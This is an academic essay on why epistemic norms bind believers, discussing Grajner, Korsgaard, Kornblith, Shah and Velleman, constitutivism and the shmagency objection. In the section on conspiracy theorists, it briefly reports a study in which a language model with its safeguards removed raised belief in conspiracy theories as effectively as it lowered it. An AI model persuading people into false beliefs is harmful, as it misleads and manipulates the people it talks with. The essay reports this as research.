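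Still, the rustle is a sign of a lion for the antelope as much as for a park ranger. A small child who looks for her toy where she saw it fall is also responding to evidence, long before she thinks of herself as a believer. So evidence can support beliefs even if no one has an epistemic identity. Grajner can accept this and say that the child becomes obligated to follow evidence as she learns to reflect.

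He should say that the obligation depends on the ability to reflect, because adults form most of their beliefs without reflecting. He should also say that "human" refers to this ability and not to a species. Otherwise a Martian who examined her beliefs as carefully as we do would have no obligation to follow her evidence.

### One source for morality and belief

Grajner regards epistemic and moral authority as "two sides of the same coin". Epistemic norms concern beliefs, moral norms concern actions, and neither kind reduces to the other, but both get their authority from the value of humanity. He counts this common source as an advantage over rival views. For example, someone might say that by their nature beliefs aim at truth and actions aim at well-being. Grajner thinks the shared structure of these two explanations is a much weaker similarity than a common source.

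He is right that the rival accounts don't automatically give belief and morality the same source. But his account doesn't either, unless we add Korsgaard's theory of moral obligation, and defenders of the rival accounts can add a moral theory too. David Gauthier, for example, tried to derive morality from self-interest. An instrumentalist who accepted Gauthier's theory could say that epistemic and moral norms both bind people because following them serves their goals. This combined view might be false, but it would be as unified as the one that relies on Korsgaard.

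It is also debatable how much unity we should want. Callahan considers it far from settled that practical and epistemic reasons should have similar sources. *Unifying Moral and Epistemic Praiseworthiness* (2026) examines praise to test the popular view that moral and epistemic normativity are two species of one genus. On one attractive theory, people deserve moral praise when their actions show a morally good will. The paper argues that an epistemically good will can't explain epistemic praise in the same way, and that the two kinds of praise are alike only at a more structural level. This structural likeness is closer to the similarity that Grajner finds too weak.

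Korsgaard notes another difference, which arises for realists about reasons. On their view, an action that the reasons support is everything it should be, whereas a well-supported belief may still be false. She compares having a reason for belief to having a clue. She thinks that constructivists, who trace reasons to the activity of the people who have them, needn't accept this difference. But Grajner stays neutral about the nature of epistemic facts, so he can't simply adopt her solution.

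Moral and epistemic norms may not depend on the same value. An account of morality has to explain why other people's humanity matters. Samuel points out that many moral duties are owed to someone in particular. You wrong a friend if you break a promise to them, but you don't wrong strangers if you promise yourself that you will smile at them and then don't. Believing something careless about the dust on your desk wrongs nobody else, so if humanity explains why it is a failure, it must be your own humanity. Grajner leaves out Korsgaard's argument that people must value the humanity of others, since he can explain epistemic norms without it. But he needs that argument, or something like it, to show that morality has the same source.

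A common source might also make it harder to keep the two kinds of norm apart. Kornblith imagined securing world peace by believing something on bad evidence. If the evidence norm has authority only because humanity is valuable, we can ask why that value doesn't count in favour of the belief. A Kantian would reply that we should respect humanity, not simply do whatever benefits it most. Grajner would then have to explain how someone who believes a falsehood to prevent a war fails to respect humanity, in herself or in anyone else.

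## People whose identity tells them to ignore evidence

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Korsgaard's theory of obligation implies that people can be obligated to do the wrong things. In his comment on her lectures, he described a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The man is loyal to his clan, looks after his community, and approves of his way of life when he reflects on it. If obligations come from identities that people endorse on reflection, he seems obligated to carry out the killings that his code demands. According to Grajner, Cohen concluded that endorsing an identity shows only that something matters to a person, not that genuine moral principles have authority over him.

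In 1996, Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso hasn't thought far enough. If he asked why he should be strong and honour-bound even when he is tempted not to be, he would find that being so matters only because his own humanity matters. If her other arguments work, he would then have to value everyone's humanity and give up being a Mafioso. Grajner takes her to conclude that the man's obligations aren't genuine. But *Self to Self* (Velleman 2020) quotes a passage in which she rejects this as an "easy way out". She says the obligations are real in a sense, "not just psychologically but normatively", because a law that someone makes for himself binds him until he makes another.

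Velleman thinks this concedes a lot. Nobody can change his identity instantly, so when a rival threatens the clan, the Mafioso has a real reason to shoot him. The Mafioso's humanity gives him a reason to stop being someone who has such reasons, but acting on it may take him a long time. Velleman finds this version of Kant's ethics plausible, although it implies that some people sometimes have insufficient reason to do what morality requires. *Deep Reflection*, a defence of Korsgaard, replies that neither Cohen nor Velleman recognises how much immoral action results from inadequate reflection.

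In 2009 Korsgaard gave a different reply, arguing that a person can't be a genuine agent without respecting humanity in himself and in everyone else. On her view, the Mafioso reacts favourably to some things and unfavourably to others, but he doesn't really value anything, and he fails to make himself into a unified agent. This is hard to believe of a man who plans for years and keeps his word at great personal risk. Rose-Barry argues in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* (2017) that Korsgaard's account of action doesn't deal adequately with evil.

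Even a Mafioso who did value humanity might put his clan first. Brown makes this point in *Kantian Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Identities*, using the French philosopher Vincent Descombes's example of a university rector who is also a Nazi. Descombes thinks the rector is mistaken by his own standards, because a rector's job is to promote learning and he uses the post to serve the party. Brown answers that the rector might know he is a bad rector and think it more important to be a good Nazi.

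### A conspiracy theorist who values humanity

Grajner recognises that conspiracy theorists pose the same problem for his view. His examples are people who believe that the earth is flat, that humans aren't changing the climate, or that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged. These people feel no conflict between their beliefs and who they are.

Suppose Dora believes that officials rigged the 2020 election. She prides herself on seeing through official stories, and would think less of herself if she took an auditor's word about it. Grajner thinks Dora's epistemic reasons get their authority from this epistemic identity, which requires her to dismiss the audits.

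Grajner doesn't think Korsgaard's replies to Cohen can help him here. According to both replies, the Mafioso fails because he doesn't value humanity, but a conspiracy theorist may value it as much as anyone else. Dora might even campaign about the election *because* she values humanity, since she thinks the officials wronged millions of voters.

Velleman's concession would be harder to accept in Dora's case than in the Mafioso's, because it would imply that she has real epistemic reasons to disregard the audits until she becomes a different sort of person. But Velleman himself says that a person can change the character and circumstances that help to determine what she has reason to do, whereas the evidence she has to cope with depends on what the world is like. The standard for belief, truth, is also fixed, so a believer can't decide which considerations will count as showing that she is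 right. If so, an identity can give a Mafioso reasons for action in a way that it can't give Dora reasons for belief.

### Two ways to become consistent

Grajner replies that conspiracy theorists are incoherent, and would realise it if they reflected without bias. They accept what scientists say about how ordinary objects behave, or about parts of climate science other than climate change, but rely on spurious evidence for one small group of beliefs, so they treat similar sources differently.

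This describes many people well. Suppose Dora believes that officials cheated in one contest but accepts that her candidate for the Senate won, although the same officials counted both votes from the same ballot papers. She owes us an explanation of why they would cheat in only one of them.

She may have one, however. People often trust a source on one subject and not on another. A patient can trust a drug company's account of how a pill works but doubt what it says about the side effects, because the company has a motive to play them down. Dora thinks the officials had a motive to lie about the presidency but not about the Senate. Her policy of distrusting people who have reason to lie is consistent. Her view is flawed because she has no good evidence that they lied, not because it is incoherent.

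If Dora does admit to a tension, she can resolve it by accepting the presidential result or by rejecting the Senate result as well. Coherence gives her no reason to prefer one over the other. She might well reject both results, decide that the corruption went further than she had supposed, and end up with two baseless beliefs instead of one.

Dora's beliefs could be coherent. Suppose she is 90% confident that there was fraud, and an audit then reports that there was none. Whether the report should change her confidence depends on how likely she thinks such a report would have been with fraud and without it.

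| | Dora trusts the auditors | Dora thinks the auditors are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean report if there was fraud | 10% | 95% |
| Chance of a clean report if there was none | 95% | 95% |
| Confidence in fraud after a clean report | 49% | 90% |

Both columns obey the laws of probability, and in both Dora updates by conditioning, as Good's theorem requires. In the second column the audit doesn't change her opinion, because she expected a clean report whatever had happened. We can criticise her only by saying that she wasn't justified in being so sure the auditors were corrupt.

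Grajner might answer that *unbiased* reflection would rule this out. But if reflecting without bias means giving evidence the weight it deserves, this answer relies on the evidence norm without explaining why that norm binds Dora. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, makes the related complaint that Korsgaard can't adequately justify the critical resources people use to assess their own identities.

It is also unclear what the value of humanity adds to the reply. An instrumentalist could also tell Dora to treat similar sources alike, because she will make fewer mistakes that way. Grajner could say that the value of humanity explains why coherence matters, but that would give Dora no more reason to trust the officials about both contests than to distrust them about both.

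### Could someone be consistent all the way through?

The philosopher Sharon Street uses the term "ideally coherent eccentrics" for people whose values are bizarre but fully consistent. One example comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a mildly uncomfortable one on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was plainly irrational. Street argued in 2009 that if the man really is consistent, he is making no mistake, because people's reasons depend on what follows from their own values. She also argued that a thoroughly consistent eccentric would be much stranger than we tend to picture.

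*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, a 2009 reply to Street, describes one way the man's week might go. When Tuesday begins at midnight, his preferences change and he bitterly regrets having scheduled the operation. His earlier and later selves are effectively at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday one suffer. He looks much less coherent once we consider his week in this detail.

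Filling in the details has a similar effect on conspiracy theorists. Someone who believes that the earth is flat and wants to be consistent has to explain why her friend in Sydney is going to bed when she is getting up, why ships disappear over the horizon bottom first, and how airlines in the southern hemisphere keep to their timetables. She has to suspect pilots, sailors, surveyors and eventually her friend. Most people who call themselves flat-earthers haven't done this work, and Grajner is probably right that they would run into trouble if they tried. But it seems that a flat-earther with enough extra suspicions could be as consistent as Dora is in the second column of the table.

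Street's view concerns reasons for action. If we extended it to belief, this person would have no reason to give up her theory. Grajner wants to say she has one, but his appeal to unbiased reflection can't show this, because she would reflect and find no tension. If he replied that she is a rational believer whatever she thinks of herself, he would have the same trouble explaining her motivation as he had with Lee's.

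One might object that her exceptions are arbitrary. Velleman gives the example of a person who lets himself overeat because it is Tuesday. He can accept "overeat on Tuesdays" as a general rule without approving of overeating every day, but we would call the day an excuse, not a reason. The exception in "Believe the officials, except about the presidency" looks like the same kind of excuse. But a rule can be arbitrary without being inconsistent, and condemning it then requires a standard beyond consistency. The objection will therefore seem right to readers who side with Parfit and wrong to those who side with Street.

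### How conspiracy theorists respond to evidence

Real believers may be much less rigid than these imaginary ones, and psychologists have tried to find out. Some think that people reason in ways that protect the beliefs that mark them as members of a group. In 2017, Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues published a well-known experiment on this idea with 1,111 Americans. Each participant saw a small table of invented results, which showed either whether patients who used a skin cream got better or whether crime fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. To read either table correctly, participants had to compare proportions, not just pick out the biggest number.

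On the handgun question, people who were good with numbers were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Among people who were worse with numbers, the gap was 25 points. Kahan's group inferred that people with more skill use it to defend their side. This part of the finding has not held up well, as Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans in 2023.

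The gap between welcome and unwelcome answers is also hard to interpret. Someone who already believes, perhaps on decent evidence, that handgun bans reduce crime has reason to double-check a table that suggests otherwise, even if she has no political loyalties. To show that identity causes the gap, researchers have to separate its effect from the effect of prior beliefs, which is hard because the two usually go together.

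Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested conspiracy beliefs more directly in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. Some then had a three-round written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, which argued against that evidence, while a control group talked to it about an unrelated topic. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, equivalent to a fall from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The reduction was still there two months later, and it also appeared among people who said the theory was important to their identity.

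Follow-up experiments suggest that the conversations worked because of the evidence in them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2025 that the conversations lost their effect when the model was not allowed to use facts and evidence. In another experiment that year, with 955 participants, Esther Boissin and colleagues told some people they were talking to a human expert, and the effect was about the same.

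These results support Grajner's description of actual conspiracy theorists. If discarding evidence were essential to their identities, a patient answer to their own evidence should have left them unmoved or made them angry. Many seem to accept the norm of following evidence but to have had bad information. The results also fit an instrumentalist account, on which almost everyone has picked up a general habit of responding to evidence because it is useful. Most participants still believed their theory at the end, though less firmly.

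Such experiments can't show that anyone *ought* to respond to evidence. If no participant had changed their mind, Kelly would still say that the evidence gave them reasons to, and the fact that many did doesn't prove him right. In a study that Costello and other colleagues released in 2026, a model argued either for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it, 2,724 in all across three experiments. With its safeguards removed, the model was as good at increasing belief as at reducing it. People's tendency to be moved by what looks like evidence is a psychological fact, and it operates when they are being misled as well as when they are being corrected.

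### When a conspiracy theory benefits the believer

Dora may benefit a lot from believing her theory. Suppose she made her closest friends at weekly meetings about the election and would lose them if she changed her mind. An instrumentalist has to say whether she should follow the evidence anyway.

How much a false belief harms someone depends on what else the belief affects. A man who thinks that doctors are lying about vaccines may fall ill as a result, so Kornblith's toaster argument applies to him directly. Dora's vote will almost certainly never decide an election, so being wrong about politics does her hardly any harm, and she enjoys the friendships. Willoughby could treat her like the husband with the hotel receipts, and say that her friendships may outweigh her epistemic reason to accept the audits.

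The instrumentalist can say more if Dora cares about other people, as Grajner supposes conspiracy theorists often do. She wants to protect voters and to see wrongdoers punished. If the officials counted honestly, her campaign does nothing for the voters and torments innocent people, so her false belief frustrates the aims that led her to act on it. Her concern for humanity therefore gives her a reason to find out what happened, even if humanity isn't the source of epistemic norms.

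That argument would fail if she cared only about the company at her meetings. The instrumentalist would then have to admit that she may have good reason to keep believing, even if her neighbours have good reason to criticise her for it and stop relying on what she tells them.

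## Accounts that start from belief, agency or reason itself

Dora would lose her friends if she stopped believing that officials rigged the election. But if someone asks her whether she should go on believing it, she will talk about ballots and auditors, not her friends. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, argue that anyone who considers such a question has to answer it this way because of what a belief is. Constitutivists, who derive the authority of norms from what it is to believe or to act, hope to build on ideas like this.

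### Truth in the concept of belief

People can treat a proposition as true without believing it. A detective might assume that the butler is lying to see what follows, and keep the assumption only as long as it is useful. According to Shah and Velleman, beliefs are different because people form and revise them in response to evidence. They also think it is part of the concept of belief that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, so someone who calls an attitude a belief is already applying this standard to it. Ralph Wedgwood also holds that truth is the standard of correctness for belief.

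Shah and Velleman's main evidence is a feature they call transparency. When a president says that Iraq is hiding weapons of mass destruction, a listener may wonder, "Should I believe that?" She can answer only by working out whether Iraq is hiding them, though she could *assume* it for other reasons, such as to plan for the worst. Shah (2003), in *How Truth Governs Belief*, infers that truth isn't an optional goal in such deliberation. Any listener who has established that the weapons exist can conclude, without a further premise, that she should believe in them. If truth were an optional goal, she would also need the premise that it is good to believe the truth about them.

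This gives constitutivists an advantage over instrumentalists. Constitutivists can explain that McGrath gave the cat as his reason, and not the benefits of true belief, because those benefits have no bearing on the question he was answering.

Shah and Velleman argue that transparency shows more than that beliefs respond to evidence, because this response alone can't explain both how people deliberate and how they go wrong. A father who is led by wishful thinking to believe that his son didn't cheat really does believe it, so an attitude can be a belief even if it responds to evidence quite weakly. But if a weak response to evidence were all we had in mind when we asked what to believe, we could weigh the evidence against our own comfort. We can't, because the standard of correctness controls our thinking when we ask ourselves that question, though many beliefs form without our asking it.

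Velleman had earlier held that belief *aims* at truth and that the standard follows from this aim, as an archer's target determines what counts as a good shot. But a person who sees a tree believes it is there without aiming at anything. If "aiming" covers any process that tracks the truth, including eyesight, the standard no longer follows, because how something works doesn't settle how it ought to turn out. Velleman therefore gave up the derivation. In 2006, Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen defended the view that belief aims at truth. He argued that people necessarily adopt this aim when they deliberate about what to believe, and that this explains transparency without a norm. His proposal explains why Dora talks about auditors once she has asked herself the question, but it doesn't give her a reason to ask it.

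It is also hard to formulate a suitable norm. "You ought to believe something if and only if it is true" would require everyone to believe every truth, including the number of unicycles in Mexico City. Daniel Whiting therefore proposed the permission that you *may* believe something if and only if it is true. *The transparent failure of norms* (Sullivan Bissett and Noordhof 2019) argues that only a permission is plausible and that it can't explain transparency. If the listener concludes that Iraq has the weapons, a permission allows her to believe it but leaves open whether she should.

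### Good beliefs and good knives

Hanson (2024), who thinks constitutivism suits epistemic norms better than moral ones, points out in *How and When to be a Constitutivist* that chess has two kinds of norms. Someone who breaks the rules for moving the pieces isn't playing chess, while someone who ignores good strategy is playing it badly. If the concept of belief does contain a standard, the evidence norm has to resemble the norms of strategy. Otherwise the father's wishful thinking wouldn't be belief at all, and we couldn't criticise it as a bad belief.

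But even if a false belief is a bad belief, it doesn't follow that the person who has it ought to give it up, because people can have good reason to settle for a bad example of something. Flowerree, in *Epistemic Schmagency?*, compares beliefs with knives. A good knife is sharp, but a person who is using one to tap out a rhythm has no reason to sharpen it.

In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) agrees that a standard for beliefs needn't bind anyone. He describes John, who has an untreatable cancer but feels well and never takes the simple test for it. John's belief that he doesn't have cancer is false, yet Papineau thinks John has done nothing wrong. If epistemic norms had an authority of their own, we would have to weigh John's failing against the distress he avoids, and Papineau can't see how anyone would do this.

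In 2006, David Enoch raised a general version of this worry, known as the shmagency objection. He directed it at attempts to derive norms of action from what it is to be an agent, including Korsgaard's idea that people make themselves unified agents by acting on principles. Ferrero's *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) quotes a speech Enoch wrote for a creature that is very like an agent but lacks the aim of constituting itself. When a philosopher objects that it isn't really an agent, it replies that it is "perfectly happy being a shmagent". To show that it ought to change, the philosopher would have to give it a reason to be an agent, and Enoch argues that this reason can't come from the norms of agency.

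Flowerree applies the objection to belief with the example of Alex, who reads that people who overrate themselves and their prospects are happier and more successful. The psychology is contested, but Alex accepts it and decides to become a "schmeliever", someone who lets optimism govern her beliefs. A constitutivist can tell her that she will be a bad believer, or no believer at all, but she already knows this and prefers to be happy. Papineau imagines a community of schmelievers. Their perceptions produce something like beliefs, which guide their actions as ours do, but they have no general rule that these states should be true. They can still be careful about questions that matter to them, and Papineau thinks they do wrong only when an error damages something of moral, personal or aesthetic value.

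Perhaps human beings can't become schmelievers. Papineau is willing to grant that we can't help matching our beliefs to our evidence, but this wouldn't show that we ought to. If you could win a valuable bet by not blinking, and nothing would hurt your eye, you might still be unable to stop yourself, but that wouldn't mean you ought to blink. Flowerree gives the example of Sam, whose paranoia convinces him that the postal service is spying on him. Sam may never escape his condition, but although there is a standard for being thoroughly paranoid, he has every reason to fall as far short of it as he can.

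These examples show that a norm doesn't gain authority merely because people can't avoid it. But truth may still have authority, since Sam's case is unusual: he has a reason to resist evidence because paranoia is ruining his life, and most people have no comparable reason.

### What agents need to believe

Even if the nature of belief gives people no reason to follow epistemic norms, the nature of agency might. Grajner describes Mitova's 2016 proposal that the hallmark of agency is a drive to make sense of things. On this view, people can't act unless the world makes sense to them, and it can't make sense unless they respect epistemic norms. For example, a traveller who sees everyone suddenly leave the platform won't know what to do until she has some idea why. Mitova thinks neither form of constitutivism about belief easily explains how epistemic norms motivate people and have authority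 over them.

However, Dora's theory also makes sense of the world, since it explains the election result, the clean audits and her neighbours' refusal to listen. Mitova could answer that an explanation only really makes sense of things if it respects the evidence. But then a person could apparently act without making sense of the world in this stricter way, as Dora does when she organises a meeting.

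Flowerree also starts from agency, drawing on Korsgaard's account of action. Flowerree thinks that beliefs are part of an action, as paint is part of a painting, whereas instrumentalists treat true beliefs as aids to successful action. If a woman carries a bucket to the barn because she believes there is a well behind it, we can't fully describe what she is doing without mentioning that belief. Flowerree concludes that believing is part of being an agent, and believing well is part of acting well. Alex should therefore be a believer because she is an agent.

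Alex can agree that she needs beliefs in order to act. But if she applies for a job because she overrates her chances, her action is as intelligible as it would be if she were right. Flowerree adds that an agent needs to represent the world as it is in order to change it, and this holds for most of what Alex does. But Kornblith could say the same, and the point doesn't rule out a few exceptions for flattering beliefs. It also isn't clear that Lee, whose agnosticism about the climate affects nothing he does, is a worse agent for it.

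### Whether anyone can stand outside agency

Alex could try to reject Flowerree's answer by asking why she should be an agent. People can stop playing chess to consider whether it is worth playing, but Ferrero argues that they can't stop being agents to consider whether agency is worthwhile, because asking for reasons and weighing them is what agents do. Even someone who decides to make herself unconscious is acting for reasons until she succeeds. A shmagent who argues with a philosopher is also acting for reasons, so it can't really be indifferent to agency.

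Velleman doubts that the shmagent has asked a proper question. He argues that something can be correct only by some standard, so asking whether to be an agent without assuming any standard is like asking whether a telephone, rather than a tree, is correct. This doesn't satisfy Enoch, who holds, according to Flowerree, that telling someone she is the kind of person who does something never answers her question of why she should do it. Flowerree thinks the two sides are at an impasse. Constitutivists believe that reasons exist only within agency, and realists believe that reasons don't depend on it, so each side's argument assumes what the other denies.

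Perhaps the shmagent's question doesn't need an answer. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Flowerree's example of a driver who can't think why she is driving, but should still keep to the right, seems to support this. But she should keep to the right because she might otherwise kill someone, not because of what driving is. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also holds that philosophers have greatly overestimated the objection, but says that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from.

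Whether the objection works against Korsgaard depends on how demanding agency is. Ferrero takes agency to be only the capacity to respond to reasons and to ask for and give them, which anyone who argues with Korsgaard has. But Enoch's shmagent refuses something more demanding, the aim of making itself a unified agent. It seems that a person could ask for reasons and act on them while caring very little about unity. To answer Enoch, Korsgaard has to show that such a person is already committed to self-constitution. Ferrero's argument doesn't show this, since he leaves aside what norms might follow from agency. Similarly, Dora asks for and gives reasons all the time, but that doesn't show that she is committed to the evidence norm.

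### Kantian rules for belief

Several philosophers have looked for rules of belief in the principles that Kant thought reason imposes on action. Alix Cohen's *Kant on Epistemic Autonomy* argues that the same normative demands apply to believing and willing, although they are different activities.

According to Grajner's summary, Catherine Elgin first distinguishes someone who merely finds herself with beliefs from someone who, on reflection, endorses both her beliefs and her ways of forming them. Elgin then adapts Kant's idea of a community whose members make its laws together. She holds that a person should accept only what she could advocate as a lawmaker in a "realm of epistemic ends". For example, a chemist who discards the measurements that spoil her result would have to defend this as a practice for her whole field, and her colleagues would reject it because they could no longer rely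 on one another's results.

The villagers who read omens are a harder case for Elgin, because they might all endorse the practice. She can reply that people should endorse only methods that serve their epistemic ends, and that reading omens doesn't. But then the practice is wrong because it fails to serve those ends, regardless of what the villagers would agree to.

Cohen proposed a different test in 2014. A person's maxim, the policy on which she forms a belief, passes if she could will that everyone follow it. Andow (2023), in *Epistemic deontology, epistemic trade-offs, and Kant's formula of humanity*, quotes Cohen's example of someone who ignores evidence against a belief because she wants it to be true. If everyone did this, she could never tell whether other people's beliefs reflected the facts or their wishes. She depends on others for much of what she knows, so she can't consistently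 will such a world.

Cohen thinks the test also rules out refusing to believe what anyone says, because if everyone refused, the practice of telling people things would disappear. Andow objects that the policy would still be coherent, just as a person can have a policy of not eating turnips in a world without turnips.

Another problem is that the test seems to condemn or excuse Lee depending on how narrowly we describe what he is doing. His policy might be to ignore new evidence on subjects where nobody will ever rely on him. If everyone followed this policy correctly, testimony would be as reliable as it is now.

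### One groundless belief for many true ones

Andow is mainly interested in epistemic trade-offs, in which someone would improve her beliefs overall by forming one that she has no grounds for. In his example, a Truth Fairy offers Adriana a great many true beliefs and very few false ones if she believes a certain proposition. She has no reason to think the proposition true or false, and the Fairy doesn't promise to make it true.

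Andow gives no numbers, so suppose Adriana would otherwise have 700 true beliefs and 200 false ones, and the Fairy offers her 950 true and 10 false. Some philosophers hold that a belief is permissible if it produces the best available balance of truth over falsehood. On this view, Adriana may accept the offer, because a balance of 940 is better than one of 500. But, as with Worsnip's angel, the reward gives her no epistemic reason to believe the proposition.

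We might try to solve the problem by forbidding trade-offs between propositions. Andow replies with the case of Tatiana, the last child who believes in fairies, which she does on a whim and against compelling evidence. Unknown to her, one fairy is left, and it may die if she stops believing. Her belief makes its own truth more likely, but it is still unjustified.

Selim Berker argued in 2013 that such cases reveal a deep mistake in treating beliefs as instruments for reaching epistemic goals. The case against trade-offs rests partly on a comparison with ethics, where many people think it wrong to sacrifice one person for others because each has a separate life. Sharadin, in *Epistemic Consequentialism*, considers whether propositions are separate in a similar way, and argues that the comparison doesn't support a ban on trade-offs. This seems right, because Adriana would be giving up something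 of her own for a larger benefit to herself, which is more like having a painful injection than like sacrificing a neighbour.

Cohen's test doesn't forbid the bargain either. If everyone accepted such offers, people would be better informed and their testimony more reliable. Andow therefore uses another of Kant's formulas, which requires us to treat humanity, or rational agency, in ourselves and others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Tatiana violates this formula because a false belief could interfere with her own plans, and she accepts this risk just to satisfy a whim.

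Adriana is harder to criticise, because the Fairy's gift would make her a more capable agent. Andow compares accepting it with deceiving someone for her own good. Suppose you want to go down a frightening water slide, and a friend advises you to sit at the top until you feel ready, knowing that the slide is so slippery that you will go straight down. He has helped you do what you wanted but bypassed your judgement about how to do it. Adriana would have to treat herself this way, with the part of her that wants the reward presenting the proposition as true to the part that will believe it.

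This may explain what is wrong with accepting the offer, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the belief. If the Fairy put the belief into Adriana's head while she slept, Adriana wouldn't have deceived anyone, but she would still have a belief without grounds. If she noticed this in the morning, she ought to reconsider it.

Kurt Sylvan's account applies to the belief itself. In *Respect for Truth and the Normativity of Epistemic Rationality*, Sylvan asks why epistemic rationality should matter, since a rational person can be mistaken about nearly everything. He wants to show that believing irrationally is worse than breaking a rule of grammar or etiquette. In a later paper that Grajner discusses, Sylvan argues that accuracy is the fundamental epistemic value and that a justified belief is one that *respects* accuracy. People respect accuracy by letting their evidence determine what they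 may believe. Someone who correctly guesses how many specks of dust are on her desk has an accurate belief but hasn't respected accuracy. Adriana would be promoting accuracy without respecting it, like someone who lies to stop five other people from lying.

The difference between promoting accuracy and respecting it also helps explain why we needn't pursue trivial truths. Respect for accuracy, unlike a desire for the truth on every subject, gives Worsnip no reason to count the unicycles in Mexico City, just as respect for privacy doesn't oblige anyone to increase the amount of privacy in the world. He can ignore the subject, but if he comes across good evidence about it, he mustn't believe the opposite of what that evidence supports.

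### Grajner's charge

Grajner objects that none of these four accounts bases epistemic norms on anything of intrinsic value. A person can still ask why she should respect accuracy, rationality or a universal law. Defenders of these accounts might say that nobody could be an epistemic agent without respecting these things. Grajner answers much as Enoch would, by asking why being an epistemic agent matters.

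Grajner grants that several of these accounts had another purpose. Elgin aims to explain how people select good methods of forming beliefs, Sylvan to explain justification, and Cohen to determine which maxims are permissible. Their accounts may be correct about these subjects even if they don't explain why anyone should care about epistemic norms. Grajner's objection therefore shows at most that they need a supplement, which his own theory could provide. Sylvan's question is less clearly different from Grajner's, since he asked why rationality matters. But he asked why it matters from the epistemic point of view, while Grajner asks why anyone should care about that point of view.

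The objection is weakest against Andow. Grajner complains that Andow doesn't explain why rational agency has unconditional value. Andow admits that he hasn't defended Kant's principle, but he takes his definition of humanity from Korsgaard, and Grajner also assumes his own starting point without defending it, so a sceptic who can question Andow's assumption can question Grajner's too.

Andow also explains more with the assumption. Grajner's appeal to the value of humanity didn't explain why the father who refuses to believe that his son cheated should follow the evidence rather than his loyalty. Andow can say that the father is using his rational agency merely as a means to comfort, at the risk of a false belief that will hinder him later. But this explanation depends on the risk. If a man decides on a whim what the kings of ancient Assyria were called, and the belief can never interfere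 with anything he does, it is hard to see how he has failed to respect his own agency.

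## Whether usefulness needs something valuable in itself behind it

Grajner objects to both instrumentalism and other Kantians' accounts because they don't base epistemic norms on anything of intrinsic value. If a person should follow the evidence because it helps her get what she wants, she can ask why getting it matters. Kornblith thinks it is enough that everybody wants something, but an argument of Korsgaard's, if it works, shows that he is wrong.

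### Why wanting something may not be enough

The argument comes from *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, which Korsgaard published in 1997 and reprinted in 2008. Most philosophers accept the instrumental principle, that people should take the means to their ends, and argue about whether reason requires anything more. Korsgaard asks why reason requires people to follow the instrumental principle in the first place.

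Suppose Ruth has a bad tooth. She wants to keep it and knows she will lose it unless she sees a dentist, but she is afraid of the drill and stays at home. She seems to break the principle that we should take the means to our ends. But if her end is simply whatever she wants most, then at the moment her end is to avoid the drill, and staying at home achieves that. On this account, nobody who understood their own situation could ever break the principle. Korsgaard argues that philosophers in Hume's tradition therefore can't explain how the principle guides anyone.

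The lecture *The Myth of Egoism* (1999) distinguishes irrationality from simple mistakes. Someone who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of vinegar, thinking it is vodka, has the facts wrong, but her action makes sense given what she believes. If people always did what they thought would serve their ends, every failure to serve those ends would be a mistake of this kind. Telling Ruth "You ought to see a dentist" would then only be a prediction that she would go if she understood what the visit would do for her, not a recommendation.

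To say that Ruth is failing, we have to hold her to an end, keeping her tooth, even though she wants something else more. Korsgaard thinks the strength of Ruth's desires can't justify holding her to it. Kong (2012), in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, quotes Korsgaard's claim that people must be able to say of some ends that "there are reasons for them, that they are good". Korsgaard concludes that people aren't required to take the means to their ends unless some ends are themselves required.

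Korsgaard restates part of this view in *How We Can Be Free* (2024). A desire for health may prompt someone to think about exercising, but only her decision to pursue health gives her a reason to exercise. If she has no reason to pursue the end, she has no reason to take the means. Korsgaard also points out that the instrumental principle isn't itself hypothetical, since it applies to every rational being whatever her ends, even though the advice to exercise depends on a person's aiming at health.

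### Kornblith's answers

This last point is awkward for Kornblith. If people ought to follow the evidence because it serves their goals, it seems they ought to do what serves their goals, whether or not they have the further goal of doing so. Once he accepts one norm of that kind, he needs a reason not to accept "follow your evidence" as another.

*Against All Reason?* responds to the same problem by arguing that there is no instrumental norm of reason. Such a norm would have to be one that people could break and could reasonably be expected to follow, and the paper finds no version that meets both conditions. It holds instead that each requirement to take some means comes from a desire. Kornblith could say the same, but then Ruth ought to see the dentist relative to one desire and ought to stay at home relative to another. These are two standards for judging her, each like the betting rule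 in blackjack, and we still need to know whether either binds her.

The strength of Korsgaard's argument also depends on whether Kornblith starts from desires or values. In Kornblith's original article, the norms apply to anyone who *values* anything, and valuing health seems to involve thinking it worth having. In *Normativity and Natural Knowledge*, he makes the norms depend on having desires of any sort, and Korsgaard's argument is stronger against this version.

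Ruth can escape the advice to see a dentist by giving up on her tooth, but she can't escape Kornblith's norms this way, because she would have to give up all her ends. This advantage explains why his norms apply to everyone, but not why they bind anyone. If no single desire gives Ruth a reason to take the means to satisfy it, having many desires doesn't give her a reason either.

A better reply is that people can be bound to take the means to ends they don't think good. Imagine a smoker who believes he shouldn't smoke but sets off to buy cigarettes, knowing that he needs his wallet and has left it on the table. Leaving the wallet behind is foolish, apart from anything wrong with buying the cigarettes. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, argues that people can commit themselves to ends without endorsing them. Kong similarly objects that Korsgaard confuses standards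 of efficiency with moral ones. A Mafioso who sets out to kill someone seems committed to the means, even if he never asks whether the killing is permissible.

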